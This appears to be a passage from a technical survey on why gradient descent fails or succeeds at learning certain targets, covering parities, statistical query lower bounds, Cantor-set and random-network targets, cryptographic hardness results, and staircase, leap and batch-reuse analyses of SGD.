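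*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves a general bound on the variance of the gradient across N uncorrelated targets. At any setting of the weights, this variance is at most G²/N, where G² is the sum of the mean squares of the slopes s_j. The bound holds for any architecture, with squared error or standard classification losses. A larger network can increase G, but a polynomial increase does not help much when N is exponential. For example, N is 2^d if any subset of the d inputs may be relevant.

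They also trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, which is wide enough to represent every parity of d inputs. Its accuracy fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 it did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

Each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which inputs belong to S. With 100 inputs, slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to find S in about a million operations by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations. Gradient descent fails because it averages over examples, which discards the information in the individual equations.

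The same problem arises with continuous inputs. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) studies targets of the form ψ(⟨w, x⟩), where ψ is a periodic function such as sine and w is an unknown direction. For Gaussian inputs and many other smooth distributions, the variance of the gradient across directions of w is exponentially small in both the input dimension d and the length of w. A shallow network can represent such a target. The error surface is flat nearly everywhere except very close to the solution, though it may have no false minima.

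### From a weak gradient to failed training

A small variance does not by itself prove that training fails. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), an early version of work by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon, points out that a suitable algorithm could reconstruct a parity from the gradients on a list of random examples. Even the exact average gradient differs very slightly between targets, and a cleverly designed network might amplify the differences.

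Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, closed this gap for gradient descent with large batches and a little random noise in every step. They measure difficulty by cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two targets drawn independently from the same family. For random parities of k inputs out of d, two draws are the same parity with probability 1/N and are otherwise uncorrelated, so the cross-predictability is 1/N.

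The proof compares two training runs, one on the real labels and one on labels chosen by coin flips. With coin-flip labels, the average gradient is just the part that does not depend on the target. If the cross-predictability is low, the real gradient differs from this by so little that the noise hides the difference, and the weights follow nearly the same path in both runs. Abbe and Sandon obtain

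accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^(1/4),

where C is the cross-predictability, m is the number of fresh examples per step, σ is the size of the noise and J is the total length of the gradient steps in the coin-flip run. J is at most polynomial if the network, the step size, the number of steps and the largest allowed slope are all polynomial.

At moderate sizes this bound is weak. For ten inputs out of 100 and unlimited m, the fourth root of C is about 1/2,000, so the bound excludes perfect accuracy only if J/σ is below about 1,000. A sharper version for parities replaces the fourth root with a square root, which is about 1/4,000,000. But as d grows, noisy gradient descent on the full distribution can learn random parities of k inputs in polynomial time if and only if k stays constant.

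The theorem is about a parity picked at random, but it can also show that gradient descent fails on a particular one, such as the product of the first half of the inputs. If the starting weights are random and favour no input, renumbering the inputs doesn't change the chance of success, so if gradient descent fails on a typical parity of that size, it also fails on this one.

The noise can be exponentially small, far below what would matter if it affected the labels, but there has to be some. Abbe and Sandon note that without it, a designer could start parts of the network at local maxima, where the smallest early change grows over time. Assuming some noise is reasonable for ordinary hardware, because rounding errors have a similar effect.

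### Statistical queries

Many lower bounds for gradient training are bounds on a larger class of algorithms, called statistical query learners, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. A statistical query learner submits a function q(x, y) of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q over the data to within a tolerance τ. It never sees a training example, but it may choose each query based on earlier answers. An efficient learner must use polynomially many queries and a tolerance no smaller than one over a polynomial.

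Each entry of a gradient is an average of this kind, so gradient descent with limited precision is a statistical query learner. Principal component analysis and most other standard methods in machine learning also have statistical query versions. No efficient statistical query learner can learn parities, whatever kind of predictor it produces.

The statistical query model leaves out methods that use examples individually, such as Gaussian elimination and SGD on small batches. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed how the power of SGD depends on batch size and gradient precision. They studied SGD that averages gradients over b examples per step, with each entry rounded to a multiple of ρ. If b is much larger than log(d)/ρ², SGD is no more powerful than statistical queries. If b is below 1/(8ρ), there are networks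 on which SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. With ρ = 1/1024, or about ten binary digits, imitation is possible for batches of fewer than 128 examples, while the statistical query limit applies only to batches well above a million. The power of SGD between these two sizes is unknown.

Changing one example in a batch of b changes the average gradient by about 1/b, so if the rounding is finer than that, the gradient can still carry information about a single example. This applies even when gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, provided the precision is fine enough for the number of examples.

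### Starting weights that make SGD universal

Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD with one example per step can learn anything that any polynomial-time algorithm can learn from polynomially many examples. For each such family of targets, there is a polynomial-size network, with suitable starting weights, on which SGD reaches almost the same accuracy as the best such algorithm. A designer can construct the network in polynomial time without knowing which target from the family produced the labels. The result still holds with a small amount of noise in every step. For example, SGD on such a network learns random parities almost perfectly.

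The construction is a computer built out of neurons. Some weights serve as memory, and the rest of the network is a circuit that runs the chosen algorithm. The circuit is designed so that each gradient step writes the right values into memory. For parities, the algorithm could be Gaussian elimination.

In the universal network, the designer has already supplied the learning algorithm, and SGD only runs it. Ordinary training starts from random weights in a standard architecture, which contains no such algorithm. Abbe and Sandon do not propose the construction as a practical method, but it matters for theory because proving a limit on SGD in general would also prove a limit on all efficient algorithms. A limit specific to SGD therefore has to include some restriction, such as on the starting weights, the noise or the batch size.

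They proved some limits of this more specific kind. For example, SGD fails on parities if it changes far fewer than d/log d weights per step and stores each weight with modest precision. They also conjectured that with random starting weights, low cross-predictability between the target and the random network is enough to make SGD fail, even without noise. If the conjecture is right, the universal construction has little bearing on networks that people train.

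### Fractals and the triangle wave

Parities are hard to learn even though shallow networks can represent them. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz used fractals to look for targets whose difficulty might come from depth. Their simplest example is the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. Points that remain are labeled +1, and points in the gaps are labeled −1. A network with 2n + 1 layers of ten neurons can classify these points perfectly, because each block of layers can fold the left and right copies of the set on top of each other, much as the tent map folds an interval. A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many neurons.

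Whether gradient descent can learn the set depends on where the negative examples are. If many lie in the large gaps removed in the early rounds, a shallow network can classify most points correctly. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz call this a coarse distribution. In the finest distribution, all the negative examples come from gaps removed in the last round, so each piece left before that round has negative examples in its middle third and positive examples on both sides.

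A randomly initialised ReLU network bends at relatively few points, and these are unlikely to fall inside the tiny remaining pieces. On each piece, the network is therefore a straight line. The positive and negative examples have the same average position, so a straight line cannot separate them, and their contributions to the gradient cancel exactly. For a network with 101 layers of 100 neurons, 50 rounds are enough to make the average gradient zero and the error 1/2, with a probability of at least 99%. The same network could represent the target perfectly. (The pieces are then about 10^(−24) wide, so ordinary 64-bit numbers could not even distinguish most of them.)

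The theorem shows that exact gradient descent cannot take its first step. SGD would move, because the gradients in a finite batch do not cancel perfectly. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that SGD would still be very unlikely to find a good solution on such a flat surface, but this argument is less formal.

Their experiments used milder cases. The researchers trained networks on 50,000 examples from a two-dimensional Cantor set with five levels. On a coarse distribution, a sufficiently wide five-layer network had almost no error, and deeper networks did better than shallow ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the researchers moved the negative examples to finer levels. It did not fall this way for one fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, when the network was wide enough, perhaps because five levels of it are not very complicated.

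From these results they conjectured that gradient descent cannot train a deep network on a target if shallow networks can do no better than guess at it. In 2021 Malach and colleagues proved a version of this for gradient descent on a network of any depth, with standard starting weights and inputs spread uniformly over a cube. A class of functions weakly approximates a target if some member beats the trivial predictor by at least one over a polynomial. If three-layer networks cannot weakly approximate the target, even at more than polynomial width, then polynomially many steps of gradient descent on the deeper network leave its error almost unchanged.

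Like the parity argument, the proof uses the correlation between the target and s_j. Near a standard starting point, s_j is not very steep as a function of the input, so a three-layer network can approximate it closely. If s_j had a noticeable correlation with the target, that network would too, and it would weakly approximate the target after all. The correlation must therefore be negligible for every weight. The weights then stay close to where they started, so the argument applies again at the next step.

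For the triangle wave, a direct calculation gives the same conclusion. Suppose each point is labelled +1 where the wave is above half its height and −1 where it is below. With n doublings, the label changes sign about every 2^(−n). A function with slope at most L changes by at most about L·2^(−n) between neighbouring stretches of +1 and −1, so its correlation with the label is at most of that order. At n = 43, 2^(−n) is about 10^(−13). Rescaling the gradient to a normal length would not help in practice, because at larger n a computer would round the gradient to zero.

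The theorem assumes exact gradients over the whole distribution and smooth activations rather than ReLU. It also requires a fixed input dimension, because the width of the three-layer network grows exponentially with that dimension. Under these conditions, a target that three-layer networks cannot weakly approximate must be extremely steep. Malach and colleagues attribute the failure of training to this steepness, which depth makes possible, rather than to depth itself. The theorem therefore does not show that deep targets are unlearnable in general.

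They also proved a result for statistical query learners in which the number of inputs can grow. An efficient learner can do slightly better than guessing on a family of targets if and only if some polynomially long list of fixed features weakly approximates every target in the family. To see why a learnable family must have such a list, suppose we answer every query as if the labels were unrelated to the inputs. The learner then asks about the same polynomially long list of functions whatever the target is. If a target has no noticeable correlation with any function on the list, those answers are also correct for that target, and the learner finds out nothing about it. Every learnable target must therefore correlate with some function on the list, which makes that function a useful feature.

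This is consistent with the proof that fixed features cannot efficiently approximate a single ReLU neuron, because that proof concerns high accuracy, while weak approximation needs only a small advantage over guessing. A deep target can therefore still be learnable if some crude, simple predictor has that advantage. The theorem does not guarantee that training can build on it to reach small error.

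### Random deep networks

Triangle waves and Cantor sets are special constructions, and a network whose weights are all random might be a more typical deep target. Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, analysed such networks with d neurons in each layer, each of which outputs +1 or −1.

If two different inputs have correlation c at one random layer, their expected correlation at the next is (2/π)·arcsin(c), which is always closer to zero. In a very wide network, a correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.71 after one layer, 0.14 after five and 0.015 after ten. Even very similar inputs therefore receive nearly unrelated labels. Cross-predictability can also be computed by averaging over pairs of inputs instead of pairs of targets, so unrelated labels mean low cross-predictability. Das and colleagues used this to prove that the resources a statistical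 query learner needs grow exponentially with depth. If the depth grows faster than log d, no efficient learner of this type exists.

Some signal remains at every depth. Multiplying all the weight matrices together without the activations gives a linear function whose correlation with the target falls to about 80% of its previous value with each added layer, and is about 0.01 at 20 layers. Polynomial-time learners can therefore beat guessing by an amount that shrinks exponentially with depth, and the lower bound means that statistical query learners cannot do fundamentally better.

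Das and colleagues conjectured the same result for ReLU networks but could not prove it. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) later proved exponential lower bounds for a wider range of activations, if the target network is wide enough.

Das and colleagues also tested the prediction by training one network on labels produced by another. The target networks had 512 inputs, 50 neurons per layer and between 2 and 20 layers, and each labelled 10 million training examples. The trained network had the same shape as the target or was slightly deeper. When the target had few layers, the trained network almost always ranked positive examples above negative ones, but when it had many, the ranking was no better than chance. With the sigmoid, a smooth activation, performance was still high at 11 layers and fell abruptly to chance beyond that. Doubling the width of the trained network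 made no significant difference.

These experiments suggest that, at least for random targets, the theory applies beyond an artificial class of algorithms. But they do not show that useful deep functions behave like random networks. In a random network, small changes to the input scramble the label, whereas an image of a dog usually still shows a dog after a few pixels change.

### Trees of nonlinear functions

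Noise stability is resistance to small changes in the input. Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, showed that deep trees of functions generally lack it. In their trees, the inputs are independent, and each node combines the outputs of branches that share no inputs. A node's nonlinearity, ε, is the share of its variance that the best linear function of its inputs cannot explain.

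Suppose we corrupt the inputs at random so that each one has correlation ρ with its original value. If a node's output takes only two values, the correlation between its original and corrupted outputs is at most

(1 − ε)·ρ + ε·ρ².

This is smaller than ρ whenever ρ is below 1. The output becomes an input to the next level, so the correlation shrinks exponentially over many levels.

For example, in a tree where each node outputs the majority of three values, ε is 1/4 and the exact correlation after one level is (3/4)·ρ + (1/4)·ρ³. If we flip each input with probability 5%, so that ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.55 after five levels and 0.17 after ten. Each node is stable on its own, since a majority vote tends to correct occasional errors, but repeating it over many levels makes the whole tree unstable.

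A noise-sensitive function has little correlation with low-degree polynomials. Li and Mossel show that a polynomial's degree must grow exponentially with the number of levels to keep a fixed correlation with the target. When the inputs are divided among separate branches, a tree on d inputs has at most log₂ d levels, so a degree exponential in depth can still be only polynomial in d.

For typical nodes, Li and Mossel's lower bound on the resources that noisy gradient descent needs grows only polynomially with d, so it does not rule out efficient learning. The bound grows faster than any polynomial when every node is uncorrelated with linear functions of its inputs, as in a tree of two-input parities, which computes a large parity.

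They do prove superpolynomial lower bounds for trees with ordinary nodes, but in a harder setting called agnostic learning, where the labels need not come from any function in the family and the learner must do nearly as well as the best function in it. These bounds don't rule out learning the same functions from clean labels.

The tree structure also does not guarantee instability when nodes can output more than two values. Li and Mossel give an example in which every node is nonlinear but outputs a copy of its first input along with the result of a majority vote. The tree's output then has a constant correlation with the tree's first input, however deep the tree is. Nonlinear layers are therefore not enough to make a deep target hard. The difficulty depends on whether some simple information about the inputs reaches the output.

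### Small networks that no efficient algorithm can learn

The universal construction shows that any limit on all possible SGD training must also apply to every efficient algorithm. Such limits exist if certain computational problems are as hard as they appear. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), researchers have derived them from pseudorandomness, public-key cryptography and problems that seem hard on average.

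Pseudorandom functions are the clearest example of targets that give gradient descent no signal. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a completely random function. An algorithm that efficiently learned it from examples could predict its value on a new input, and so could distinguish it from a random function. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) explains that the usual way to prove a class of functions hard to learn is to show that it can express such a cryptographic function. Polynomial-size networks can express any efficient computation, so they cannot all be efficiently learnable if such cryptography is secure. A more interesting question is how small and ordinary a network can be and still be hard to learn.

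Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, proved that networks with one hidden layer of only about (log d)² neurons can be hard to learn. The output is the sum of the neurons, clipped to between 0 and 1. The hidden-layer weights are random, for example Gaussian, but the inputs can follow any distribution, including one chosen based on those weights. In this setting, no efficient algorithm can reach a mean squared error of 1/10 for most choices of weights.

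Daniely and Vardi's assumption concerns random logical puzzles. Each constraint lists K conditions on true-or-false variables, at least one of which must hold. With enough random constraints, almost certainly no assignment satisfies them all. They assume that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish such puzzles from solvable ones, even when the number of constraints is a large power of the number of variables, provided K is large enough. This assumption concerns average difficulty and is stronger than P ≠ NP. They think it unlikely that anyone could base hardness of learning on P ≠ NP alone without a breakthrough in complexity theory.

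Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a hardness result without specially designed inputs. Their inputs are standard Gaussian, the labels have no noise, and the target is a ReLU network with two hidden layers and weights of polynomial size. They assume that Learning with Rounding is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell random numbers from the rounded remainders of a secret vector's inner products with random vectors. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these networks to a sufficiently small error, and that error need not be exponentially small. They also proved a lower bound for general statistical query learners without a cryptographic assumption.

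*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, if the labels contain a small amount of Gaussian noise. The proof relies on a related assumption about noisy remainders, known as continuous learning with errors. It starts with periodic targets, the kind Shamir had shown to produce flat gradients.

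### What hardness says about real tasks

A worst-case theorem shows that no algorithm succeeds on every function in a class, but the hard functions may be very unusual. An average-case theorem shows that most functions in the class are hard, but only for one way of choosing them at random.

| Target | How the target is chosen | Inputs | Learners that fail | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
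| Parity of a growing number of inputs | At random | Uniform | Noisy gradient descent with large batches | None |
| Deep network of on-off neurons | At random | Uniform | Statistical query learners | None |
| One hidden layer | At random | Worst case | All efficient algorithms | Random logical puzzles are hard |
| Two hidden layers | Worst case | Gaussian | All efficient algorithms | Learning with Rounding is hard |

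None of these theorems shows that a particular practical task is hard. Like Hsu's bound, they apply to a whole family of targets, or to one target combined with a restriction on the algorithm, and a real task may belong to a much easier subfamily. If a network learns to recognise objects in photographs, then that task, with those inputs, is not one of the hard cases.

The theorems rule out some explanations of that success. A small network's ability to represent the target is not enough to explain it, because many such targets are hard to learn. Daniely and Vardi's result also rules out any explanation that relies only on a property shared by most random weights. Shamir's paper argues more broadly that well-behaved inputs alone, or a well-behaved target alone, are probably not enough. Besides the periodic targets, it considers small ReLU networks with almost any weights. Shamir shows, again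 under a hardness assumption, that each of these networks has some input distribution on which every efficient algorithm fails if it is unaffected by invertible linear changes to the inputs. Gradient descent is one of these algorithms if the data are first whitened, which is a common form of preprocessing.

A positive theorem therefore needs conditions on the target and the inputs together, or additional help such as labels for intermediate steps. Parities can become learnable with such labels, with a different input distribution, or when the number of relevant inputs is small and fixed. With three relevant inputs out of 100, the typical correlation can be as large as 1/400, which is small but detectable with a realistic amount of data.

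## Functions learned one step at a time: sparse parities and staircases

When the inputs are uniformly random, the parity of many of them gives gradient descent almost no signal. The same parity can become learnable if a simpler function of the same inputs correlates with the label. The distribution of the inputs or other terms in the target can create this correlation. Most theorems of this kind concern two-layer networks.

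### Parities with correlated inputs

Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, kept the same target but changed the input distribution. The label is the parity of an unknown set of k of the d inputs, where k is odd and at least 3. In half of the examples, all d inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the k relevant inputs are all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the other inputs are random.

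If an odd number of inputs are all equal, their product has the same value as each of them. In the second half of the data, every relevant input therefore equals the label. Over the whole distribution, a relevant input has a correlation of 1/2 with the label, and an irrelevant one has a correlation of 0. (If k were even, the label would be +1 throughout the second half, and this signal would disappear.)

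Daniely and Malach train both layers of a two-layer network by gradient descent, using exact averages over the distribution. At the starting weights, the gradient for each weight is a correlation with the label, so in suitable neurons it is large for the relevant inputs and close to zero for the others. They choose the first step so that a penalty on large weights cancels the random starting weights, leaving only the gradient. After this step, some neurons (at least 4% of them when k = 3) have nearly equal weights on the relevant inputs and nearly zero weights elsewhere.

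The output of such a neuron depends only on the sum of the relevant inputs, which determines their parity. With three relevant inputs, the sum can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the corresponding parities are −1, +1, −1 and +1. A weighted sum of ReLU-like neurons with different slopes can reproduce this alternating pattern. After the first step the inner weights hardly move, so the rest of the proof resembles the proofs for fixed features, except that the features now suit the target.

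For features chosen in advance, Daniely and Malach prove a lower bound on the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − label × output) and equals 1 for a predictor that always outputs zero. Suppose a method uses N features with values between −1 and 1, and its coefficients have norm at most B. Then for some set of k relevant inputs, with k at most d/16, its average loss is at least

1/2 − √N·B / (2^k·√2).

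With 40 relevant inputs, a million features and B equal to a million, this is more than 0.499. Fixed features may handle the half of the data where the relevant inputs are equal, but they make almost no progress on the uniform half.

The guarantee for the trained network is also useful only when d is impractically large. The theorem covers k up to about d^(1/10), but its error bound is small only if d is much larger than k^34, ignoring constants. For three relevant inputs, k^34 is about 10^16. Most of this requirement probably comes from the proof technique.

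A more basic limitation is that the input distribution makes the relevant inputs easy to find. A program could identify them from roughly log d examples by measuring each input's correlation with the label. The result separates gradient descent from fixed features, but it doesn't show gradient descent overcoming the difficulty of parities. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) extends the approach to more general input distributions, for which one gradient step may not produce good enough features and a second step has to improve them.

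### The staircase

Any function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of products of those inputs, and the products are uncorrelated when the inputs are uniformly random. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied targets such as

x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + … + x1x2⋯xk,

where each product adds one input to the previous one. More generally, a target has the staircase property if each of its products of two or more inputs contains another of its products with exactly one input fewer. The coefficients must also not be too large or too small.

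One experiment compared the staircase with its last term alone, using 30 inputs and k = 10. In both cases, SGD trained a network with five layers of 40 ReLU neurons in the same way. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no real progress on the last term, which is a product of ten inputs. While it was learning the staircase, its output began to correlate with the shorter products first and the longer ones later.

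The proof uses a less ordinary network, with sparse random connections and neurons that square their input. The algorithm trains one neuron at a time, layer by layer. Each neuron has at most two active inputs, a and b, and can compute their product because ab = (a + b)²/2 − 1 when both are ±1.

If the target is x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 and every neuron starts at zero, the mean squared error is initially 3, with each term contributing 1. Training goes through many neurons without changing them. For example, a neuron connected to x2 and the constant 1 could output x2, but this would not reduce the error because x2 is uncorrelated with the target. Eventually, training reaches a neuron connected to x1 and the constant 1, which learns to output x1, and the error falls to about 2.

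The rest of the target is x1x2 + x1x2x3. A later neuron, connected to the first one and to x2, can now reduce the error to about 1 by learning x1x2. A third neuron multiplies that result by x3, and the error falls almost to zero.

If the target is x1x2x3 alone, the process never starts. No single input or product of two inputs is correlated with this target, so every neuron stays at zero.

The same mechanism works inside a single neuron of an ordinary network. Suppose the neuron computes σ(w1x1 + w2x2 + …). Apart from a constant factor, the term x1x2 in the target contributes

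average of x1x2 · x2 · σ′(w1x1 + …) = average of x1 · σ′(w1x1 + …)

to the gradient for w2. This is zero while w1 is zero but can be large once w1 has grown. Learning x1 therefore creates the signal for x2, and the two together create the signal for x3.

Some parities are staircases in disguise. Suppose each input is independent but has mean 1/2 instead of 0, and write x_i = 1/2 + c_i. Then

x1x2x3 = 1/8 + (c1 + c2 + c3)/4 + (c1c2 + c1c3 + c2c3)/2 + c1c2c3,

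which is a staircase in the centred inputs c_i. Abbe and colleagues expected their theorem to extend to such inputs, for parities of about log d inputs, but they proved it only for uniform ones.

### Merged staircases and leaps

The 2021 theorem guarantees polynomial-time learning for an unusual network, but it does not establish which targets an ordinary network can learn. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) studied which targets SGD can learn with fully connected two-layer networks in the mean-field scaling. They fixed the number of relevant inputs, used each example only once, and allowed a number of examples proportional to d.

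The merged-staircase property is a looser version of the staircase. A target has this property if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one input that has not appeared before. A new product does not have to extend any single earlier one. For example, x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1x2x3x4 qualifies, because all four inputs appear before the last product. But x1 + x1x2 + x3x4 does not, because x3 and x4 appear only in x3x4, which therefore adds two new inputs at once.

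The condition is necessary for learning from this many examples. Each weight starts at about 1/√d, which is effectively zero when d is large. For the target x1 + x1x2x3, the weights on x2 and x3 can each grow only if the other is not zero, so if both start at zero, they stay there.

The condition is also nearly sufficient. SGD with suitable settings learns targets that satisfy it, except when their coefficients fall in a set of measure zero. One exception is x1 + x2 + x1x3 + x2x4. Swapping x1 with x2 and x3 with x4 leaves this target unchanged, so training keeps the weights on x3 and x4 equal, and the network cannot learn which of them multiplies x1.

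The main proof uses an activation that is a polynomial of degree 2^(8P) near zero, where P is the number of relevant inputs. With three relevant inputs, the degree is about 17 million. For the plain staircase, mild conditions on the activation are enough. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, a network with a shifted sigmoid activation learned the terms of the four-step staircase, again in order of increasing degree.

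To cover targets outside this class, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, defined the leap of a target. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one product adds, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. A merged staircase has leap 1, and x1x2x3 has leap 3. The target x1 + x1x2x3 + x2x3x4x5x6x7 has leap 4, because the last product adds x4, x5, x6 and x7.

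They conjectured that for almost all choices of coefficients, SGD needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, each on a fresh example, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent comes from the size of the first gradient. A neuron's response to a product of k inputs is proportional to the product of the k corresponding weights, which is about d^(−k/2). The gradient for one of those weights has one fewer factor, so it is about d^(−(k−1)/2). Detecting a signal of that size above the sampling noise takes about d^(k−1) examples.

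With 1,000 inputs, a target of leap 1 therefore needs about a thousand examples. A target of leap 3 has a first signal of about 1/1,000 and needs about a million examples. The table gives more cases, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Target, with d = 1,000 | Leap | Examples for SGD | Examples for fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 1 | 10^3 | 10^9 |
| x1 + x1x2x3 | 2 | 10^3 | 10^9 |
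| x1x2x3 | 3 | 10^6 | 10^9 |
| x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 3 | 10^6 | 10^18 |
| x1x2x3x4x5x6 | 6 | 10^15 | 10^18 |

With fixed features, the number of examples needed depends only on the target's degree, so adding intermediate products does not help. With SGD, adding x1x2x3 to the product of six inputs reduces the number needed by a factor of a billion. The second row also shows that a target that narrowly fails the merged-staircase condition, with leap 2, needs only a logarithmic factor more examples than one that meets it.

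Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs. Their targets are single products, or chains in which each product contains the previous one and adds a leap of at least 2. Their modified SGD trains the first layer and then the second, and projects the first-layer weights back into a bounded range. They needed the projection because the error does not shrink while only the first layer is training, so the weights would otherwise keep growing.

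Their simulations did not use these modifications. In one, SGD trained both layers of a network with 100 inputs and 300 neurons at once. The target was the sum of x1 and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in separate drops with long plateaus between them. The network learned x1 after roughly d steps, the next two products after about d³ steps each, and the last after about d⁴, or 100 million. These step counts match leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

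### One relevant direction

With Gaussian inputs, the target may depend on a direction that mixes all the input coordinates. The simplest case is a target g(z) with z = ⟨w\*, x⟩, where w\* is an unknown unit vector. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analysed how SGD finds w\* when the learner knows g.

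The difficulty depends on the information exponent k of g, which is the degree of the first nonconstant Hermite polynomial that correlates with g. The first four such polynomials are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian, so z³ − 3z has exponent 3, while z³ has exponent 1 because it correlates with z.

A random starting direction has an overlap m of about 1/√d with w\*, or 0.03 when d = 1,000. Near the start, the pull towards w\* is proportional to m^(k−1), so it is strong from the beginning if k = 1, grows in proportion to the overlap if k = 2, and is very weak at first if k is 3 or more. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that training needs about d examples for k = 1, d·log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for larger k, up to logarithmic factors. With substantially fewer examples, the overlap stays close to zero.

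With 1,000 inputs, learning the direction in z³ takes on the order of a thousand examples, but subtracting 3z from the target raises this to about a million. SGD uses nearly all of those examples to find a noticeable overlap, and then needs only a number proportional to d for the rest. Common activations such as ReLU and the sigmoid have exponents of at most 2, so learning is this slow only for more unusual choices of g.

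Leap complexity extends the information exponent to functions with several relevant directions. With Gaussian inputs, powers also count toward the leap, so z³ − 3z has leap 3 even though it depends on only one direction.

### Using the same examples again

All these sample counts assume that SGD uses each example once, but practical training usually goes through the data many times. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues conjectured that reusing examples could reduce the number needed only to about d^max(leap/2, 1). The bound comes from methods that use the labels only through averages of the label times some function of the input. The gradient of the squared error has this form when each example is used once.

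Dandi, Troiani and colleagues disproved the conjecture in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024). They showed that for many targets, two gradient steps on the same batch of examples are enough to find the relevant directions, with a batch size proportional to d regardless of the leap.

The first step adds a multiple of each example to the weights, in proportion to its label y. When the same example comes up again, the neuron's input has shifted by an amount that depends on y. This changes σ′, so the second gradient contains averages of F(y)·x for some nonlinear function F, as well as averages of y·x. In effect, gradient descent has transformed the label. For y = z³ − 3z, the original label gives no signal because the average of y·z is zero, but transforming it to y³ gives a strong signal because the average of y³·z is 324.

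Dandi and colleagues tested this target with one ReLU neuron, 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples. After two steps on the same batch, the neuron had a clear overlap with the relevant direction, but it had none when each step used a fresh batch. Once the overlap exists, another batch of size proportional to d is enough to learn the target accurately.

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, worked out how much transforming the labels can help. They defined the generative exponent as the smallest information exponent that any transformation can achieve. An extreme example is y = z·ξ, where ξ is random noise with mean zero. The average label is zero for every z, so the information exponent is infinite. But squaring the labels makes their average proportional to z², so the generative exponent is 2.

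If the generative exponent is g, any efficient statistical query learner needs at least about d^(g/2) examples, and Damian and colleagues give an algorithm that succeeds with about d^max(g/2, 1). About d examples are enough to determine the answer by exhaustive search over directions, but that search is far too slow to run. When g is above 2, efficient statistical query learners therefore need more examples than exhaustive search does. At g = 4 and d = 1,000, they need about a million, compared with about a thousand for the search. Smooth targets exist for every value of g.

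Polynomials have a generative exponent of at most 2. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) proves that SGD on a two-layer network can use this to learn any fixed polynomial of one direction to error ε from about d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds when SGD reuses batches on a particular schedule and trains one layer at a time.

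### Targets that reuse does not help

Reuse does not make the parity x1x2x3 easier in this way. Its label takes only two values, so any function of the label is a constant plus a multiple of the label, and transforming it cannot create a new correlation. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that if the labels contain even a little noise, researchers believe every algorithm needs computing time that grows as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant inputs.

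Symmetry also limits what reusing a batch can achieve. If g(z) = g(−z), as with z⁴ − 6z² + 3, then every transformation of the label is also even in z and so uncorrelated with z. For such g, Dandi and colleagues proved that no fixed number of steps on a batch of size proportional to d can find the direction. Longer training can still succeed when g is an even polynomial, because such polynomials have generative exponent 2 and the theorem for polynomials covers them.

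When the target applies the same function to two directions and adds the results, as in g(z1) + g(z2), a few gradient steps may find the direction z1 + z2 but cannot separate z1 from z2. The product z1z2z3 of Gaussian variables has a similar hard direction, z1 + z2 + z3.

Targets with a generative exponent above 2 need many more than d examples, even when examples are reused, and a low exponent does not always make learning efficient. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps in Single- and Multi-Index* (2026) shows that when the labels are very noisy, an efficient algorithm can need far more data than it takes to determine the answer, even in cases that look favourable. The same mechanism makes it hard to separate the individual directions in a sum of similar functions.

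### Depth and the remaining assumptions

Networks learn these targets in stages, but the stages do not require a deep network. In the 2021 proof, neurons for longer products build on neurons in earlier layers. In the 2022 and 2023 results, the same stages occur one after another during training in a single hidden layer. If the number of relevant inputs is fixed, a two-layer network of fixed width can also represent the final function to any chosen accuracy, so two layers are enough, as they are for most earlier families of learnable targets. The results are good evidence that gradient descent can use easy features to find harder ones, but they provide little evidence about functions that need many layers.

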